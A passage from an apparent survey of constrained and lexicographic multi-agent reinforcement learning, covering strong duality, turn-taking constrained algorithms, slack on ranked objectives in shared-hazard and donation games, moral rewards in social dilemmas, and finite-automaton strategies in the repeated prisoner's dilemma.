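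This affects many existing algorithms. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the convergence of these algorithms depends on strong duality, which nobody had formally proved for cooperative teams. Feng, Dorothy and Fu give a Slater condition that ensures strong duality in potential games with a shared constraint. But the usual condition, that each agent can always get strictly inside the limit, can't be enough for independent policies, because duality fails in the counterexample even though either agent can bring the cost to zero by playing 1. Their result must need a stronger condition or apply to a different problem, such as optimising one agent's policy while the others stay fixed.

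Allowing a shared coin is one way out. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, look for a constrained correlated equilibrium when each agent has private limits. They assume that every agent can get inside its limits by some margin ξ against any joint policy, and they prove strong duality for each agent's own problem of deciding when to disobey the device. Each round of their algorithm has two steps:

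1. With the multipliers fixed, add the weighted constraint rewards to each agent's own reward, and find an approximate correlated equilibrium of the resulting ordinary game.
2. Raise the multiplier on every limit that the equilibrium breaks and lower the others.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. The possible gain from deviating and the violation of the limits both shrink as 1/√T, apart from the error in step 1. If the agents must learn from experience, the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows as H⁹SA²/ε⁴, where H is the episode length, S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions available to any agent.

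The guarantee about the limits can only be about the average over rounds. In the corridor, the robots are 2 points over the limit in two rounds out of three, however small the steps are. A randomly drawn round is therefore usually a bad one, even though the mixture of all rounds is within the limit. (The theorem is worded as a bound on the expected overshoot of the drawn policy, with no credit for rounds under the limit. The corridor example contradicts that reading.)

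*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) presents an earlier method that also converges to correlated equilibria, but they are equilibria of the game with penalised rewards. Chen and colleagues object that these need not be equilibria of the original game, because nothing requires them to stay within the limits. They also prove that a test for constrained equilibrium has to include randomised deviations. In the corridor, if B always drives Fast and A always drives Slow, A can't switch to always driving Fast, because the risk would be 8 points. But it can drive Fast on one trip in three and keep the risk at 6 points. A value-based learner that compares only single actions would miss this improvement.

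Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that computing constrained correlated equilibria with private limits is intractable. This seems to conflict with the polynomial bound of Chen and colleagues, though the margin ξ may explain the discrepancy. It is also an open question whether the problem is tractable with common limits.

### Taking turns within the limit

Alatur and colleagues keep independent policies and have the agents take turns instead. They study *constrained Markov potential games*, in which a single function, the potential, rises by exactly as much as any agent's return when that agent alone changes its policy. If all agents share one reward, the potential is simply their expected return. The best feasible joint policy for the potential is always a constrained equilibrium, but finding it becomes intractable as the number of agents grows. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, therefore settles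 for any constrained equilibrium:

1. Start from a joint policy that meets all the limits.
2. Let each agent compute its best reply within the limits while the others keep their policies fixed.
3. Let only the agent with the largest gain switch to its new policy.
4. Repeat until no agent can gain more than ε/2.

Step 2 is a constrained problem for a single learner, so strong duality holds again. Each switch raises the potential by more than ε/2, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most nH in total, where n is the number of agents. The algorithm therefore ends within 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is 240 rounds.

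The algorithm must stay within the limits throughout learning. Alatur and colleagues warn that if agents may exceed a limit even slightly along the way, learning can get stuck at a joint policy that violates it. The agents must also start from a joint policy that is within the limits. With a single constraint, such a policy is easy to find, because the team can minimise the cost as if it were one learner, and the resulting deterministic policy can be split into one policy per agent.

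On a four-by-four grid, two agents headed for the same goal and had to keep their expected number of collisions at or below 0.1. They started with no collisions and ended with one collision on about 10% of runs, reaching the limit. In one solution to the penalised problem, they collided on every run.

If the agents have to learn how the environment works, the number of samples they need also depends on the *Slater constant* ζ, the margin by which every agent can stay within the limit in the worst case. If they can sample any state at will, this number grows as H⁸/(ε³ζ²). For agents that must explore without ever breaking the limit, Alatur and colleagues prove a bound of order H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²), where c is a safety margin no larger than ζ.

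*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) studies independent learners in the same class of games. It shows that if a joint policy nearly satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, it is close to a constrained equilibrium. Roughly, these conditions mean that no small change within the constraints gives a noticeable improvement.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced MACPO for agents with neural-network policies. MACPO also has the agents take turns updating within each iteration, and each agent takes into account the policies of those that have already updated. An agent maximises a linear estimate of its reward while keeping a linear estimate of its cost within a limit and capping how far its policy may move.

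Updating the agents in turn prevents two careful agents in the shared-hazard game from both starting to cut corners because neither sees a risk. In this example, the probability that both cut corners at the same time is limited to 0.5%, and each agent can change its own probability of cutting corners by at most 0.1 per update. A goes first and moves to 0.1. B takes A's new policy into account and stops at 0.05, so the joint probability is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, exactly the limit.

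When no permitted step meets the cost limit, MACPO takes a step that lowers the cost, regardless of the reward. A lexicographic learner with a threshold does the same when it falls short on tier 1, so MACPO is closer to a lexicographic learner than the label "constrained" suggests.

The companion method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, replaces the constrained step with multipliers. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it takes less computing time on most of the challenging tasks and is easy to implement, but gives no hard safety guarantee. In theory, MACPO guarantees that rewards improve and costs stay within their limits at every iteration. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) cautions that sampling errors and local approximations break this guarantee for practical neural-network policies. Although strong duality can fail for cooperative teams, Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian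 methods have done well in experiments with such teams.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made progress on scale and on private limits, but oscillating multipliers remain a problem. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, the agents repeatedly solve the game with penalised rewards, and each uses its own multipliers for its own limits. The solution is the whole sequence of policies, much as the corridor robots meet their limit only over a full cycle of three rounds. This is of limited use to a hospital that wants to stop training and deploy one fixed policy per robot.

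In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), agents communicate over a network to bring their multipliers into agreement. The remaining violation shrinks with more rounds of communication and with smaller multiplier steps. With the fixed step size used in the experiments, the multiplier stays near its best value without settling on it. If the corridor robots started with multipliers of 0 and 1, they would reach a common multiplier and share the burden equally. But they would also switch at the same moments, so the total risk would go through 8, 8 and 2 points instead of 5, 5 and 8.

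In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent updates its own multiplier after every episode, more slowly than it updates its action values. The paper assumes a condition for strong duality and cites the strong duality theorem for a single learner. A counterexample by Alatur and colleagues shows that this theorem covers a team only if its members can randomise jointly.

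*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims for convergence of the final policy instead of the average, but it has a single learner, a language model with several safety requirements. Its "optimistic" updates use both the current gradient and its change since the previous step, which damps oscillations. The method also penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy.

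A penalty of this kind would be enough to make the corridor robots' learning settle. Suppose each robot is penalised 10 seconds per unit of divergence from driving Fast half the time. Its probability of driving Fast then changes smoothly with its multiplier instead of jumping at 3.33. With the original η of 0.5, both multipliers settle at about 1.02, and each robot drives Fast on two trips in three, for a total risk of exactly 6 points.

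All these limits apply to expected costs, so enough good runs can make up for a bad one. In *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, McMahan studies stricter limits that the agents must respect at every moment. Even finding a joint policy that meets these limits is NP-hard, including in two-player zero-sum games, though McMahan gives a polynomial-time method for approximate equilibria. A first tier such as "never collide" is closer to this kind of limit than to a limit on expected cost.

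### What carries over to ranked learners

The existence result for constrained games carries over best. Slack leaves a learner a margin of ε inside its limit whatever the others do, so it meets the strong Slater condition. The limit depends on the others' policies, but in a finite, discounted game it varies continuously with them, as Altman and Shwartz's proof requires. The existence result for matrix games with two tiers and positive slack on the first should therefore extend to Markov games. The argument fails under a strict order because the margin is then zero.

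The bounds on learning time grow as the slack shrinks. If the slack takes the place of ζ in the bound of Alatur and colleagues, cutting the slack to a tenth multiplies the number of samples by up to 100. Chen and colleagues allow for multipliers of up to 2Hr/ξ, where r is the highest reward per step. With H = 100, r = 1 and a slack of 0.1 in place of ξ, the maximum is 2,000, and it goes to infinity as the slack goes to zero.

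Convergence proofs for constrained multi-agent learning apply here only if each agent's limit stays fixed. Suppose A's current route has a risk of 4%, the safest route has a risk of 2%, and A's slack is 3 points, so A's limit is 5%. If B then stops using the safest route and that route's risk falls to 0.5%, A's limit drops to 3.5%. A's current route is no longer permitted, although its risk is still 4%. This violates CA-CMPG's assumption that a joint policy stays feasible when another agent makes a permitted improvement.

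A ranked learner also has to find its limit, which requires an up-to-date estimate of the lowest cost it could achieve against the others' current policies. A therefore has to keep testing the detour, even if it would not otherwise take it. These tests take time and change the environment for B.

In some games, other agents can't affect an agent's best tier-1 value. In the shared-hazard game, for example, a careful agent always gets the full tier-1 payoff, so slack amounts to a fixed limit on how often both agents cut corners. The guarantees for fixed common limits then apply directly.

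In the corridor, slack limits what each robot adds to the total risk, whereas a common limit caps the total itself. Suppose each robot has a slack of 2 points on the total risk. A's lowest achievable total is B's contribution plus 1, so A may add up to 3 points, whatever B does. Each robot drives Fast on two trips in three, and neither can take over the other's share, which A could do under the common limit when its multiplier started lower. But with slack the total grows with the number of robots, so ten of them would run a combined risk of 30 points while each stayed within its own slack.

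## How does slack on the higher tier change who cooperates and who is exploited?

Slack on tier 1 lets a learner move some way towards what its second tier favours. Whether this makes the learner more cooperative depends on what its second tier contains, and how well it does depends on how much slack its partners have. The more tolerant agent exploits the stricter one in some games and is exploited by it in others. Two small worked examples, in which slack applies to the expected return of a whole policy, show both patterns.

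### The looser agent cuts corners

In the shared-hazard game, where harm occurs only if both agents cut corners and each gets 1 on tier 2 for cutting them, two agents without slack can switch back and forth forever. Now give A a slack of t₁ and B a slack of t₂. If they cut corners with probabilities a and b, harm occurs with probability ab. Either agent could bring this to zero by being careful, so A has to keep ab at or below t₁, and B has to keep it at or below t₂. Within these limits, each cuts corners as often as it can:

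- a = min(1, t₁/b)
- b = min(1, t₂/a)

(An agent whose partner never cuts corners has no limit and always does so.)

Suppose t₁ is larger than t₂. If A did not always cut corners, it would be using all its slack, so ab would equal t₁, which is more than B tolerates. B would then cut corners less often, which would let A do so more often. This stops only at the sole equilibrium, where A always cuts corners and B does so with probability t₂.

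| A's slack | B's slack | A's tier-2 payoff | B's tier-2 payoff | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.051 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | anything from 0.05 to 1 | 0.05 divided by A's payoff | 5% |

The amount of harm depends only on the stricter agent's slack. If A has a slack of 0.10 and B has 0.05, A uses only half of its slack. The agent with more slack gets the tier-2 reward, and a difference of 0.001 has the same effect as a difference of 0.05. If B has no slack, it always yields. Two agents without slack have two equilibria, one favouring each, and giving A any slack removes the one that favours B.

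When both agents have the same slack t, any pair of corner-cutting probabilities whose product is t is stable. If t is 0.05, both agents can cut corners 22% of the time, or one can do so always and the other 5% of the time. The equal split is fairer but gives a lower total tier-2 payoff, 0.45 instead of 1.05.

Unequal slack also helps the agents converge. With slacks of 0.10 and 0.05, two agents that start out careful and update at the same time reach the equilibrium after ten updates, although the first update leads both to cut corners all the time. With equal slacks of 0.05, they never reach an equilibrium and instead alternate between always cutting corners and cutting them 5% of the time.

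If the agents take turns, A's probability of cutting corners grows by a factor of t₁/t₂ each round. With slacks of 0.055 and 0.05, agents that start from the equal split need 16 rounds before A always cuts corners. During those rounds, an observer could easily mistake the slow drift for a stable compromise.

### Generous or greedy?

In the second game, a *donation game*, two agents each decide whether to make a gift that costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the partner. Each gains 2 if both give, but each does better by not giving, whatever the other does.

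Suppose each agent ranks its own payoff first and its partner's second, with a slack of 0.2 on its own payoff. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so an agent maximises its own payoff by never giving. With the slack, it gives with probability 0.2, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.2 and raises its partner's by 0.6. If both agents have this slack, each earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, whereas two agents without slack earn nothing. If only one agent has slack, it loses 0.2 on average and its partner gains 0.6.

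Suppose both agents rank the group's total payoff first and their own second. Each gift adds 2 to the total, so an agent with no slack always gives. An agent with a slack of 0.2 may withhold its gift with probability 0.1, which lowers the group's expected total by 0.2 and raises the agent's own expected payoff by 0.1.

| Tier 1, then tier 2 | A's slack | B's slack | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
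| Own payoff, partner's payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own payoff, partner's payoff | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Own payoff, partner's payoff | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group total, own payoff | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Group total, own payoff | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Group total, own payoff | 0.2 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The same slack makes an agent generous if it ranks its own payoff first and slightly greedy if it ranks the group's payoff first. A's payoff falls by 0.2 in the first case and rises by 0.1 in the second. These effects don't depend on the course of learning, because each agent's best policy is the same whatever the other does.

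The game also gives designers bad incentives. Suppose each designer only wants its own agent to earn as much as possible. If the agents put their own payoff first, every 0.1 of slack lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.3, so both designers will set the slack to zero and both agents will earn nothing. If the agents put the group total first, both designers will want as much slack as possible. In the shared-hazard game, each designer will want slightly more slack than the other, and every increase raises the probability of harm.

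### Slack per action and slack on the whole return

A slack of 0.2 is ambiguous unless the designer also specifies what it applies to. Slack in ranked decision problems comes largely from work on planning, where the program knows the rules of the environment in advance. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, define slack as a permitted loss in the value of the whole policy. Their algorithm enforces this limit by filtering the actions in every state, as a value-based learner does, with a tolerance of (1 − γ) times the total slack.

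The test case is a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is tired, the planner minimises the effort of manual driving first. When the driver is alert, it minimises travel time first, with 10 seconds of slack that it can use to choose roads where the car drives itself. The order of the objectives therefore depends on the state.

Wray and colleagues also relate the method to game theory by treating each group of states with its own ranking as a player. They prove that the planner's policy is a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. But the game caps each player's payoff at the best value minus the slack, so a player that has reached the cap has nothing left to gain. The result therefore does not cover agents like A and B, which use their slack for a second objective.

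In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein object that the restriction in every state is too tight. They credit Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein with showing in 2015 that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one within the slack. In their example, an agent has two routes to a goal. The first costs 0 on tier 1 and 1 on tier 2, and the second costs 1 on tier 1 and 0 on tier 2. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second route 30% of the time, which lowers the expected tier-2 cost to 0.7. A planner that must always choose the same route has to take the first, at a tier-2 cost of 1.

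They fix this by solving one constrained problem per tier, much as the policy-based learner of Skalse and colleagues does. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the older method jumped suddenly between speed and fuel use as the slack increased, while the new one traded them off more gradually.

The donation game has the same structure as this example, so whether slack applies to the whole policy or to single actions also determines who exploits whom. Suppose A and B both rank their own payoff first. A applies a slack of 0.2 to its whole policy, while B filters single actions with a tolerance of 0.2, as a value-based learner does. A gives with probability 0.2. B never gives, because giving lowers its payoff by 1, which exceeds its tolerance. B therefore behaves like a strict agent and gains 0.6 while A loses 0.2, even though both have the same slack value. If B's tolerance were 1, it would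 give every time.

In the shared-hazard game, a filter on single actions also lets the agent with the looser tolerance win, but by a different mechanism: that agent starts cutting corners first. While both agents are careful but still exploring, cutting corners lowers each agent's tier-1 value by half the exploration rate. If A's tolerance is 0.10 and B's is 0.05, A starts cutting corners when the exploration rate falls to 20%, whereas B would wait until 10%. By then A is almost always cutting corners, so B has to stay careful.

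Slack on the whole return is also shared across all rounds. If the agents in the donation game play repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, giving every round lowers an agent's return by 10, so a slack of 0.2 allows a gift in only 2% of rounds. The slack can also be shared unevenly between partners. Suppose an agent ranks the group total above its other objectives, has a total slack of 2, and meets ten partners once each. It may withhold each gift with probability 0.1, or withhold the gift from one partner and give to the other nine. If a gift is worth slightly less to one partner than to the others, the agent will withhold from that partner first, because this reduces the group total least. A separate slack for each meeting would protect every partner equally but would be somewhat less efficient.

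### How slack adds up

As with the two robots in the corridor, no agent's slack accounts for the losses that the others cause. If the shared tier is a sum of separate contributions, n agents that each give up t lose n times t in total. Ten agents that rank the group total first and each have a slack of 0.2 withhold a tenth of their gifts and lose 2 points of a possible 20. To cap the total loss at 0.2, the designer would have to give each agent a slack of 0.02 and lower it whenever another agent joined.

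The loss can also be larger than this sum. In a version of the shared-hazard game with ten agents, harm occurs when at least two of them cut corners. With a slack of 0.05 each, in one equilibrium everyone cuts corners 13% of the time and harm occurs in 38% of rounds. In another, everyone always cuts corners and harm is certain. No agent can prevent that harm alone, so each would be within its slack even if the slack were zero. Lowering the slack therefore does not always prevent the harm.

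Slack on an agent's first objective can also worsen the result on its third. Suppose robot A at the blind corner ranks safety first, its own travel time second and B's waiting time third, and that creeping past the corner makes B wait for 15 seconds. If B cuts the corner on half its trips, A takes the detour when it has no slack, and B doesn't have to wait. If A commits to one route and has a slack of 3 percentage points on safety but none on time, it creeps past the corner. The slack on safety has made B worse off, even though A's ranking hasn't changed. Miura and colleagues saw similar reversals in a simulated car race, where more slack on the first cost could allow a better result on the second, which then left less room to reduce the third.

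Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, study a related instability. Their order compares lists by their smallest component first, whichever it is, then by the second smallest, and so on. An algorithm that solves each step with an arbitrarily small error can still end up far from the true optimum. They prove that this can't happen if the possible outcomes form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. One learner's expected returns in a finite, discounted environment form such a shape, but the joint returns of several agents that randomise independently generally do not. In the shared-hazard game, for example, a slack of 0.01 on safety lets both agents cut corners 10% of the time.

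A designer can also restrict what an agent uses its slack for. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) arranges objectives in a network and attaches a slack to each link between a higher objective and a lower one. A chain gives the usual lexicographic order. In a network with branches, a robot could accept a longer trip to let another robot pass but not to save battery power.

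### Moral and fairness rewards in social dilemmas

Experiments on cooperation among learning agents mostly use moral or fairness rewards instead of ranked objectives. These rewards either replace an agent's own payoff or are combined with it in a weighted sum, so there is no protected first tier and no slack. The experiments still show which kinds of agents get exploited, and the rewards are simple enough that we can work out what a ranked version would do.

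Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired learners with different moral rewards in three repeated games. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A selfish learner maximised its own payoff. The others had one of these rewards:

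- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both payoffs.
- **Deontological:** a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round.
- **Kindness:** 5 for cooperating.
- **Equality:** a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the two payoffs are closer.
- **Mixed:** an equally weighted sum of rescaled kindness and equality.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish learner learned to always defect. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed learners cooperated with one another but kept cooperating with the selfish learner, which exploited them in every run. Only the equality learner defended itself, by also defecting. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, the selfish learner exploited its cooperative partners in a little over half the runs.

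In the stag hunt, a selfish player does best by cooperating with a cooperator, but the selfish learner ended up defecting against cooperative partners in up to 43% of runs. Defecting also lowered its own payoff by a point per round, so this looks more like a failure to learn than successful exploitation.

The mixed learner is the closest to a learner with two tiers. With equal weights, it behaved almost exactly like the kindness learner, because cooperating earns it a higher reward even when the partner always defects. Against such a partner, cooperating scores 0.4 on equality and 1 on kindness, for an average of 0.7, while defecting scores 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

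If the same learner ranked equality first and kindness second, it would never cooperate with a partner that always defects, because it would lose 0.6 on tier 1 each time it did. With a slack of 0.06, it would cooperate in 10% of rounds. Slack therefore limits how often the selfish partner can exploit it, whereas equal weights allow this in every round.

The donation game shows the same difference. An agent that maximises its own payoff plus w times its partner's never gives when w is below 1/3 and always gives when w is above 1/3, so against a partner that never gives, it loses either nothing or 1 per round. With slack, the designer can choose any loss in between, and no partner can make the agent lose more than that.

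### Choosing partners

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studies groups of 16 learners that choose their partners. Each group had eight learners of one type and one learner from each of eight other types. Four types had antisocial rewards, such as a reward for defecting or for a low total payoff. Each learner saw every possible partner's last move, picked a partner and then played a prisoner's dilemma with it.

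Cooperation reached about 70% in the groups with a utilitarian or kindness majority. In the group with a deontological majority, it settled at about 60%, although the deontological learners cooperated almost all the time. They had learned to choose antisocial partners, which then defected against them. They earned the least of all types in the game but did well on their own moral reward. Tennant and colleagues explain that the deontological norm only forbids defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, so an agent is least likely to break it if it always chooses a defector.

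A consistently cooperative agent has this problem because it still explores. The learners acted at random in 5% of games, so they defected by accident in 2.5%. With a penalty of 5, choosing a cooperator brings an average penalty of 0.125 per game, while choosing a defector brings none. A learner that ranked the norm first and its payoff second, with no slack, would also choose defectors, but it would defect against them, since the norm allows this, and earn about 1 per game instead of 0. With a slack of 0.125 per game on the norm, it could choose a cooperator, cooperate apart from accidents and earn about 3. Slack would make this agent both more cooperative and harder to exploit, because it could tolerate its accidental defections.

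Selfish learners mostly defected in these groups. The main exception was the group with an equality majority, where they cooperated nearly 40% of the time for much of the training. The equality learners also cooperated only about 40% of the time, so unconditional cooperation does not explain why the selfish learners cooperated more in this group.

### Fairness instead of a total

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, give each agent the logarithm of its own payoff plus a weight times the logarithms of the others' payoffs. Because of the logarithms, an extra point counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. The paper derives the smallest weight that makes mutual cooperation stable in a two-player dilemma:

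weight = (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. With the payoffs from Tennant and colleagues' first experiment (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1), the weight has to be at least 0.26.

At any weight from there up to 1, such an agent does best in a single round by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. A utilitarian agent in the same game cooperates with both, so a selfish learner can exploit it. But mutual defection is also stable at these weights, so the formula does not guarantee that learners will end up cooperating.

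Xu and colleagues tested the idea in CleanUp, a simulated world where agents eat apples that grow only while someone keeps a river clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent earns more by leaving it to the others. When all seven agents maximised the same fair objective, the group ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, spread fairly evenly. When they all maximised the group's total reward instead, the group ate about 40, and only two agents learned to harvest.

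The plain total by definition rewards 120 apples more than 40, so the agents must have failed to learn a good policy for it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the learning signal, because an agent that shares everyone's reward can hardly tell what its own actions contributed. When they varied the weight on the others' payoffs, 0.7 gave the best result, while both 0.2 and full altruism did worse. They concede that apples were plentiful for seven agents, so it is unclear whether the fair outcome would hold if apples were scarce.

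In a follow-up, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) have the agents update one after another and prove that the shared fair objective never gets worse from one round of updates to the next. A parameter moves this objective from the agents' total payoff towards the payoff of the worst-off agent alone. At that extreme, the worst-off agent has strict priority, but this ranks the agents, not each agent's own objectives.

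### When is slack worth having?

Slack restores equilibria and absorbs the noise of exploration. It also avoids what Wray and colleagues see as the rigidity of a strict order, which forbids taking even a minimal risk in return for a large saving. Slack is most useful when the lower tier protects others. For example, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use it to reduce the harmful side effects of an agent's main task. The agent can give up some performance on the task to avoid damage that its model of the world left out. Without slack, it could avoid such damage only when doing so didn't reduce its performance.

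The case for strict agents, which allow no slack on the higher tier, is strongest when that tier concerns a hazard that all the agents share. In the two-agent game, one strict agent is enough to bring the probability of harm to zero. But that agent always yields, so a designer who competes with others has little reason to build one. In a large group, even small amounts of slack add up to a loss that no designer chose.

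A designer who controls all the agents can favour one by giving it more slack than the others. If a hospital gives its emergency robot a slack of 0.002 and its delivery robot a slack of 0.001, the emergency robot always cuts corners in the shared-hazard game, and harm occurs in only 0.1% of rounds. When different companies supply the robots, the hospital would do better to set a common limit on the hazard, because each company would otherwise gain by giving its own robot slightly more slack than the rest.

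## Can a lower objective that only breaks ties undo cooperation?

Without slack, an agent's lower tiers only break ties on tier 1, but even this can destroy cooperation. Two policies that tie against the partner's current policy may respond differently if the partner starts to defect, and one of those responses may be what keeps the partner cooperating.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, in a setting without learning. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) considers two players who care first about their long-run payoff and second about keeping their strategy simple, because each extra part of a strategy takes a little effort to maintain.

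The payoffs below come from Rubinstein's later textbook chapter, *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games*. Both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they repeat the game forever, they can cooperate, because each can punish a defection later. According to the *folk theorem*, any feasible pair of average payoffs is an equilibrium outcome of this repeated game if each player gets at least what it can secure alone, which here is 1.

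Rubinstein represents a strategy as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the partner's action determines the next state. Tier 1 is to maximise the average payoff per round, and tier 2 is to use as few states as possible.

### How grim trigger loses its threat

The *grim trigger* strategy needs two states. It cooperates in the first and stays there as long as its partner cooperates. After a single defection, it moves to the second state, where it defects forever.

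On tier 1 alone, two grim triggers are in equilibrium. Each earns 3 per round, while a player that defected would get 4 once and then at most 1 per round, for a long-run average of at most 1. But neither player ever uses its second state. If A deletes that state, it becomes a one-state machine that always cooperates. This machine still earns 3 per round against B and is simpler, so it is A's lexicographic best response. The table shows what happens if the players then take turns switching to their best responses.

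| A's machine | B's machine | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | Grim trigger | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0 | 4 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 1 |

A's first change did not lower either player's payoff, but it raised what B could earn by defecting from 1 to 4. If both players simplify at the same moment, they both cooperate unconditionally for a while and then both start to defect. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, fails in the same way because two players using it also never enter their defecting state.

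Unlike matching pennies with a bonus, this game has a lexicographic equilibrium, in which both players always defect. Adding the second tier removes a better equilibrium and leaves this one.

### Which threats survive

A threat can survive if it uses only states that the player needs anyway. Suppose each player has a "taking" state, in which it defects, and a "giving" state, in which it cooperates. It moves from taking to giving only after its partner cooperates, and it always moves from giving back to taking. If A starts by taking and B by giving, they alternate and each averages 2 per round. If B stops giving, A stays in taking and B gets only 1 per round. B would also earn less with a single state, averaging 1.5 if it always cooperated and 1 if it always defected.

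Rubinstein requires each machine to be optimal at every stage of the game, not only at the start. This rules out permanent cooperation, which would give each player 3. The only outcomes left are permanent mutual defection and cycles in which the players take turns exploiting each other and both average more than 1. The turns can be unequal, so if A exploits B in seven rounds out of ten and B exploits A in the other three, they average 2.8 and 1.2.

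Cooperation can survive, however, if the players first show that they can punish, and if they choose their machines once and can't change them later, as in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988). A machine called *Tat-for-Tit* starts by defecting, switches to cooperation once its partner has also defected, and goes back to defecting if its partner defects again. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever. Each machine uses both of its states, and a one-state machine would do worse against Tat-for-Tit, since always defecting earns 2.5 and always cooperating earns nothing.

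After the first round, however, the defecting state is no longer needed, and a player that could still change its machine would remove it. Rubinstein's stricter condition therefore excludes Tat-for-Tit. An agent that keeps learning during play is closer to Rubinstein's player than to one that commits to a machine at the start.

Even with commitment, the second tier rules out many outcomes. In equilibrium, both machines have the same number of states, and whenever one player repeats an action, the other must repeat its own. Play in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or combine the two one-sided outcomes, but it can't include outcomes from both pairs. Suppose A always cooperates and B defects in every third round, so that A averages 2 and B averages 3.33. The folk theorem allows this because A can keep track of the rounds and threaten to punish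 B for defecting more often. But since A takes the same action in every round, it can earn the same payoff with a one-state machine, which can't punish B.

Rubinstein and Abreu also show that the payoffs from combining mutual cooperation and mutual defection are always attainable. Average payoffs close to 1 are therefore as stable as payoffs close to 3, so the second tier doesn't select a single outcome.

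### A third tier for watching the partner

The surviving threats depend on each player watching what the other does. *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity* (Banks and Sundaram, 1990) also penalises this monitoring. According to the textbook chapter, players in its model rank higher payoff first, fewer states second and fewer transitions between states third. A state needs one transition if the machine's next state is the same whatever the partner does, and two if it depends on the partner's action. With this third objective, the only equilibrium paths are sequences of one-round equilibria, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection in every round.

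For example, suppose A and B take turns. A's machine has three transitions, two from the taking state and one from the giving state. As long as B cooperates on schedule, A never uses the transition that keeps it in the taking state. If A removes this transition and alternates whatever B does, its payoff and number of states stay the same. But B can then defect in every round and average 2.5 instead of 2.

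Two delivery robots that take turns at a doorway could have the same problem. Suppose each ranks travel time first and battery use second, and can save power by switching off the sensor that checks whether the other robot has given way. While both give way on schedule, switching off the sensor does not increase travel time. Once one robot has done so, the other can stop giving way without the first detecting it.

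### Why the evolutionary results disagree

Evolutionary models describe which machines can persist in a population when a few different ones enter it. *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) keeps the ranking of payoff over simplicity but finds that only outcomes with the highest total payoff are viable. In this prisoner's dilemma, that means cooperation in almost every round, and a population of Tat-for-Tit machines is viable. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) applies the standard definition of evolutionary stability to the same ranking and proves that only the machine that always defects is stable.

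Both definitions compare an established machine with a newcomer on the same three criteria, but in a different order.

| Order of comparison | Standard definition | Binmore and Samuelson |
|---|---|---|
| First | Payoff against the established machine | Payoff against the established machine |
| Second | Fewer states | Payoff against the newcomer |
| Third | Payoff against the newcomer | Fewer states |

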